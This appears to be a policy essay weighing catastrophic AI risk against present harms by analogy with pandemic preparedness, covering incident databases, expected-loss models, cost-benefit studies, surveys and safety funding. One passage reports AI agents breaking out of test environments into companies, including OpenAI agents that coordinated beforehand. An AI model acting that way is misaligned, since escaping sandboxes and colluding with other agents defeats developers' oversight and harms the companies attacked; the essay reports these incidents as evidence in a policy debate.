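Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest case on the other side in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity and the internet did, with people staying in control of it. They therefore think bias, inequality, job losses in some occupations and the erosion of a free press matter far more than an AI takeover. They call a takeover a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, since nobody doubts that it could happen.

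### Incident counts and what they leave out

The AI Incident Database, a collection of reported harms, is the closest AI equivalent to a disease burden table. Like the observed burden of a disease, it includes only what has already happened, so a possible catastrophe adds nothing to it until it occurs.

The database is a poor guide to present harms too. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that its entries come from news reports, so it leaves out whatever journalists don't hear of or find interesting. A woman whose application a program unfairly rejected may never learn that a program was involved. Murray and Lopez built models to estimate poorly recorded diseases so that nobody would mistake missing data for an absence of harm, but nobody has done this for AI on a comparable scale. Someone who relied on the database would therefore underestimate both discrimination and the risk of disaster.

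Some harms that people list as present are also partly forecasts. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan described an American economy with average growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. Mass job loss may still come, but an official who funds retraining for it is acting on a prediction, much like one who funds research on rogue AI.

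Small incidents can give some information about large ones. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into companies from test environments that were supposed to be secure, and that the OpenAI agents had cooperated with one another beforehand. These incidents are evidence that AI systems can get past the limits their developers set, but much weaker evidence that such behaviour could end in a catastrophe. Similarly, a cluster of avian influenza cases shows that a virus can infect people but not that it will spread between them.

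Counts of such incidents will probably rise, and the rise will be hard to interpret. REPPARE, the Leeds group, showed that part of the recorded increase in disease outbreaks came from better tests. Companies now run far more AI agents than they did a few years ago and watch them more closely, which could also raise the count of incidents.

### How much depends on the probability

An expected-loss calculation can estimate catastrophic AI risk even though the incident count is zero, but it can give almost any answer, depending on the probability assumed. If extinction would kill 8 billion people, the expected deaths per year are 8 billion times the probability of extinction over ten years, divided by ten.

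| Chance of extinction within ten years | Expected deaths a year | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 80,000 | Well below pandemic influenza on any published estimate |
| 0.1% | 800,000 | Fan, Jamison and Summers' figure for pandemic influenza (720,000) |
| 1% | 8 million | Three times Madhav and colleagues' figure for respiratory pandemics |
| 10% | 80 million | More than all deaths in the world in 2016 (54.7 million) |

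Informed people hold views across this range and beyond it. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. He put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's September 2026 newsletter. He also judged current models to be low-risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think the true figure may be zero. By comparison, the highest published estimate of yearly pandemic deaths is about eleven times the lowest.

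The Dutch stockpile study suggests a way around the problem, since a minister needed to know only whether the chance of a pandemic was above a cut-off. For AI, a cut-off is easy to calculate from an estimate of how much a measure would reduce the risk, but that estimate is as much a guess as the probability.

### Alarm and interest

Fear of H5N1 led governments to stockpile oseltamivir, which was of no use against a coronavirus. The stockpiles did not make other diseases such as measles worse, except by using up money. With AI, a measure against one danger may directly worsen another. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of nonproliferation, meaning rules that limit who may have powerful AI. Such rules might help to contain a superintelligence, but they would also give a few companies more power. Releasing models openly spreads that power and helps defenders, but it would be dangerous if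 a model could escape control.

In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan add a case in which alarm produced a bad rule. In the 1990s the American government treated encryption software as something like a weapon, restricting its export and opening a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that governments accepted lasting new police powers after the invention of dynamite, so the history is mixed.

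The expert who wrote WHO's advice on antivirals was taking money from Roche, and AI has conflicts of interest on a larger scale. Nature's editors suspected that warnings of doom serve AI companies, and company heads did sign the 2023 statement. But companies also have reason to play the danger down. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from investors and from Greg Brockman of OpenAI, even though OpenAI's chief executive had signed the statement. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that by October 2026 the fund was reporting no new donations, and that funds favouring AI safety had become a major force in the American elections.

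Price describes how widely judgments of risk can differ between people with more and less of a stake in the answer. NASA's managers, like AI companies, had a schedule to keep. After the Space Shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, they told the commission investigating the disaster that they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. The physicist Richard Feynman asked the engineers, who put the risk at about one in 100.

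Even without a financial motive, influenza specialists could sincerely overrate influenza, and people who have spent a career on AI takeover or algorithmic discrimination can do the same with their own subject. Bonneux and Van Damme wanted generalists to weigh such claims when health budgets are set, but no body does this for AI.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Pandemic forecasters can use records of several centuries of outbreaks, measured fatality rates and travel data, but AI catastrophe has no past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a sound probability needs either a set of similar past events, as car insurers have, or an exact model, as poker players have. AI risk has neither, so the published probabilities are personal judgements.

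Surveys do not solve this problem. Economist Charles Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. In an earlier survey, small differences in wording had shifted the answers implausibly. The years since the 2023 statement provide little evidence either, because someone who believed the chance of extinction was 10% per decade, spread evenly, would have put the probability of three years without extinction at 97%.

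Price replies that risk managers often have to work with rough expert opinion, and that doing nothing is also a choice. Both points are right and justify using the estimates, but not trusting a budget that changes a hundredfold with them.

The danger from AI also changes every year because companies keep building new systems. The yearly chance of an influenza pandemic changes slowly enough for an average since 1700 to be meaningful, but an AI system from 2023 is a poor guide to one from 2026. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders say the race between companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. A developer that slowed down would need its competitors to do the same, a problem that viruses don't pose. Unlike influenza, however, AI has developers that governments can regulate.

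In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how much AI developers' choices might affect the risk of catastrophe. The model starts with a company that puts 50% of its computing power into making AI more capable, 45% into serving customers and 5% into safety research. Shifting computing power from customers to safety research, and spending more of it early, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another. Gan stresses that the starting figures come from a scenario and are not estimates. In both cases the cumulative hazard (the danger added up over time) falls by about half, and the model still takes the extra safety computing from customers. Some decisions about dividing resources may therefore not depend on the disputed probability of catastrophe, though they still depend on Gan's assumption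 that safety research works.

AI also differs from pandemics in having benefits, so people might accept some risk from a technology that cures diseases. In slides for a talk in November 2025, Jones (2025) asked what one-time chance of killing everyone would be worth taking for growth of 10% a year. People who mind risk very little would accept 33%. For people who are more averse to risk, and who gain less from each extra dollar as they get richer, the limit falls to 2% or less. If AI also halved death rates, even cautious people would accept 25%, because they care about their total risk of dying, whether from cancer or AI. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, set the limit far lower, at 0.28%, for an immediate risk and growth of 30% a year.

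Finally, almost every advance in pandemic funding came after an outbreak. If AI catastrophes vary in size, a small one might prompt similar progress. But governments usually improve by learning from disasters, and they could not do so if the first serious AI catastrophe caused human extinction.

### Jones's calculation from COVID-19

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) began with the pandemic. Americans in effect spent about 4% of national income on avoiding COVID-19, mostly by going out less and buying less, when the disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think AI poses at least as great a danger over the next decade, so Jones asked whether spending a similar amount to reduce that risk would be justified.

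However, people gave up the 4% in response to a virus already in their cities, not to prepare for one. In 2019, months before COVID-19, donors gave $374 million to help poorer countries prepare for pandemics. Jones accepts that the comparison has limits and that nobody thinks 4% was the ideal amount. He uses the comparison mainly to show that economists can treat extinction like any other risk of death.

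His basic formula is

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

- s = the share of income spent on reducing the risk
- η = the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%
- δ = the risk itself
- V = the value of a person's remaining life, in years of consumption

The formula assumes that a person gives up consumption until one more dollar would bring more pleasure now than it would add in expected future life. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, and average consumption is $56,000 a year, so V, the ratio of the two, is about 180. With a risk of 1% and η at 0.01, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%, so spending about 1.8% of income would be worthwhile.

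η changes with the amount spent, so Jones built a fuller model. He assumed a single 1% risk in ten years. Spending could remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's national income would remove half of that removable part. He gave no value to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of income every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He then changed one assumption at a time.

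| Change to the assumptions | Best share of income to spend each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's income removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes in 5 years | 16.9% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

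Every figure is above 5%, but changing two assumptions together can make the solution to Jones's equation zero. This happens if only a fifth of the risk is removable and a year's income would remove only a fifth of that, or if the risk is 0.5% and a fifth of it is removable. With his other assumptions unchanged, spending is worthwhile only when the risk is above about 0.24%. At 0.3%, the COVID-19 rate he began with, the best share is about 2.6%. At Hubinger's 10%, it is about 40%, and more than half of the risk would remain.

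Jones varied all the uncertain inputs at once in 10 million simulations, drawing each at random from a range. The best share of income to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. These percentages reflect the ranges he chose. He drew the risk evenly from 0% to 2%, so only one simulation in twenty had a risk below 0.1%. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts would put far more weight on risks that low.

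The model's results of zero are an argument against a vast programme but are only weak evidence about a modest one. In the baseline model, spending 1% of income every year for ten years removes only about 3% of the total risk, and a smaller programme removes proportionally less. American income is close to $29 trillion a year, so 1% is nearly $300 billion. Real safety work probably includes some cheap measures that do far more per dollar than the average, and the model leaves them out.

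Growiec and Prettner did a similar calculation with an infinite time horizon. They found that society should give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid even a risk of about 1%, and they called the present underinvestment "colossal". Like Jones, they had to assume that the spending would improve safety, as did the World Bank in its case for veterinary services.

### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

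In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley asked whether specific measures would pass the test that American agencies apply to road safety, rather than arguing for spending large shares of national income. They considered catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people and used the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

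They then proposed a set of measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years, which they thought would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

- If a catastrophe kills 5 of every 9 people, each American's risk falls by about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that is 181,500 lives saved on average.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest official value, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
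- Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, it is $646 billion.

The benefit of the measures exceeds their cost even with the lowest value of a life and the highest discount rate, and they would break even if they cut the risk by 0.06 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more likely. With that cut and less cautious assumptions, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. They gave no weight to people who might live in the distant future. They say an argument based on those people would justify extreme sacrifices that voters would reject.

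Health economists would find the case less clear-cut. At $100,000 for each healthy year gained, the benefit is about $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At the €20,000 that Lugnér and Postma used for the Dutch stockpile, the benefit would be about a fifth of the cost, or roughly equal to the cost if the measures cut the risk by 0.5 points. Transport regulators value a life far more highly than many health services do, so parts of the same government can disagree about whether the measures are worth funding.

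The itemised costs add up to about $320 billion, of which some $300 billion would go to preventing pandemics and at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance, although AI accounts for more than half of the assumed risk. By these values, a $10 billion AI programme would be worth its cost if it had about one chance in 65,000 of preventing a catastrophe. It is easy to believe that good research would meet such a low threshold, but there are no past successes to check this against.

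Shulman and Thornley make a separate argument for the pandemic measures that relies on past pandemics, not a forecast of something unprecedented, so it can't be made for AI. COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost.

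### Whether one worry crowds out the other

Political scientists have tested the part of Nature's complaint that concerned attention. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 people split between Britain and the United States in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them uniform.

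Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the third experiment they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. They thought present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Headlines about extinction raised the rating of AI's capacity to cause extinction by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not lower the rating of its capacity to cause present harms. That rating rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller amount in the third, which could have been chance.

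One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed the usual standard of significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment did not repeat this result. Overall, the results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about discrimination or job losses.

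Hoes and Gilardi did not study budgets, so their survey findings are much weaker evidence on whether spending on AI catastrophe reduces spending on present harms. A respondent can rate every danger as serious, but legislators and donors have limited time and money and must choose among them. The pandemic record on such trade-offs is mixed, since malaria aid dipped during COVID-19 although most of the pandemic money was new.

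Campaigners who fear extinction from AI may even do better by talking about its effects on everyday life. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose more when the messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. It suggests that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to picture exponential growth. This resembles the complaint that pandemic preparedness brings politicians no visible result. The risk of such messages is that a public concerned about jobs and mental health may support laws that do nothing about catastrophe.

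### Who pays for AI safety

Funding for AI safety has grown quickly without any disaster on the scale of Ebola. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of philanthropic funders, gives estimates of this funding.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
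| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| SFF (Jaan Tallinn's fund) | $35 million | $30 million |
| Four smaller funders | $16 million | $50 million |

The total is about $540 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give through one another. The table leaves out spending by governments and the AI companies' own research, which nobody has totalled reliably. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence. Gan's 5% for safety is an assumption in a model.

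The 2026 total is nearly five times what donors gave for pandemic preparedness in 2019, though the 2019 figure covered only aid to poorer countries. The 2026 total is also less than a hundredth of the 1% of American income that Jones's model supports spending in most of its simulations. Both comparisons can mislead, because a large gap between spending and expected loss does not prove that anyone knows how to spend more money well.

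Pandemic funding followed outbreaks, whereas much AI safety funding follows the share prices of AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large part of OpenAI, and Anthropic's employees are another source of donations. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reported in September that the next surge in funding depended on two companies listing their shares, and Anthropic has since listed. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years, since funders such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who pays for most of Coefficient Giving's work, probably hold a lot of AI stock.

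One of the people Chen consulted replied that this might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less in a world where AI had stalled. The reply is partly right, because a crash in AI investment would slow the work that creates the danger, whereas a virus does not become less dangerous when aid budgets shrink. But it fails if the crash ruins the funders and leaves a few well-financed developers, or a government, still building. It also doesn't address the conflict of interest, since people who gain from AI's success are choosing which of its dangers to study.

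No similar total exists for spending on present harms, partly because the categories overlap. The OpenAI Foundation's programme on AI resilience, for example, covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people, so its funding could be counted under either catastrophic risk or present harms.

### Measures that serve both aims

The best lesson the pandemic record offers AI policy may be that generic capacity is valuable, such as surveillance and laboratories that are useful against almost any disease. Narayanan and Kapoor argue similarly for what they call "no regret" policies, which help whether or not AI becomes superintelligent. These include early warning systems, mandatory reporting of harmful events, protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, more technical experts in government, and openness from developers about risky systems.

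Incident reporting could help with both present harms and catastrophic risk. A report that a chatbot encouraged a child to harm herself and a report that an agent broke out of a test environment could go to the same office, under the same law, with the same investigators. Regulators would have a source besides the news on present harms. They would also see early failures that might lead to larger ones, which would give them better evidence for estimating the disputed probabilities of catastrophe.

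Governments have started to require or set up AI incident reporting. The European Union's AI Act obliges developers to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that this duty has important limits. Unless regulators interpret it in light of its purpose, events like the Hugging Face attack and the June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal could go unreported. Hashim and Irwin write that a new American task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told one of its officials to set up incident reporting at its first meeting in October 2026. In the same week, eight states sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors.

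The risk of such lawsuits can discourage companies from reporting incidents, much as the risk of losing trade kept some countries quiet about outbreaks. A company that reports an incident also risks bad publicity and a fall in its share price, and its rivals gain if it alone is honest. Requiring every company to report removes part of this disadvantage. Countries' self-assessments under the health regulations were weak until outside teams began to check them, which is a reason for outside testing as well as reporting.

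Outside testing can cover both kinds of harm, since the same access to a model lets a tester look for bias against job applicants and for signs that the model hides its behaviour. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that people on both sides of the argument supported auditing, transparency and legal protection for safety researchers, but that they had seen no concrete federal action. They blame a government in which decisions can be blocked at too many points. Resilience requires many agencies to work together, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company. The pandemic record suggests another reason for the inaction, which is that voters don't notice when a hospital or power grid is well defended.

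Some outside work is already done by groups such as Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Stan, it runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Redwood is independent in that OpenAI does not pay it, but its money comes from people with a stake in the industry.

The overlap between measures against catastrophic AI risk and measures against present harms has limits. Clean water saves lives with or without a pandemic, but a pandemic vaccine factory does little outside one. Similarly, research on controlling systems much cleverer than people does little for a worker whom a scheduling program treats unfairly, and a ban on biased hiring software would not stop a rogue AI agent, so somebody still has to choose between such measures. With testing, officials may already be choosing privately which harms to cover. Hiscott and colleagues report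 that when the White House announced its framework for evaluating the most advanced models in August 2026, it decided not to publish it, so outsiders cannot check which harms the tests cover.
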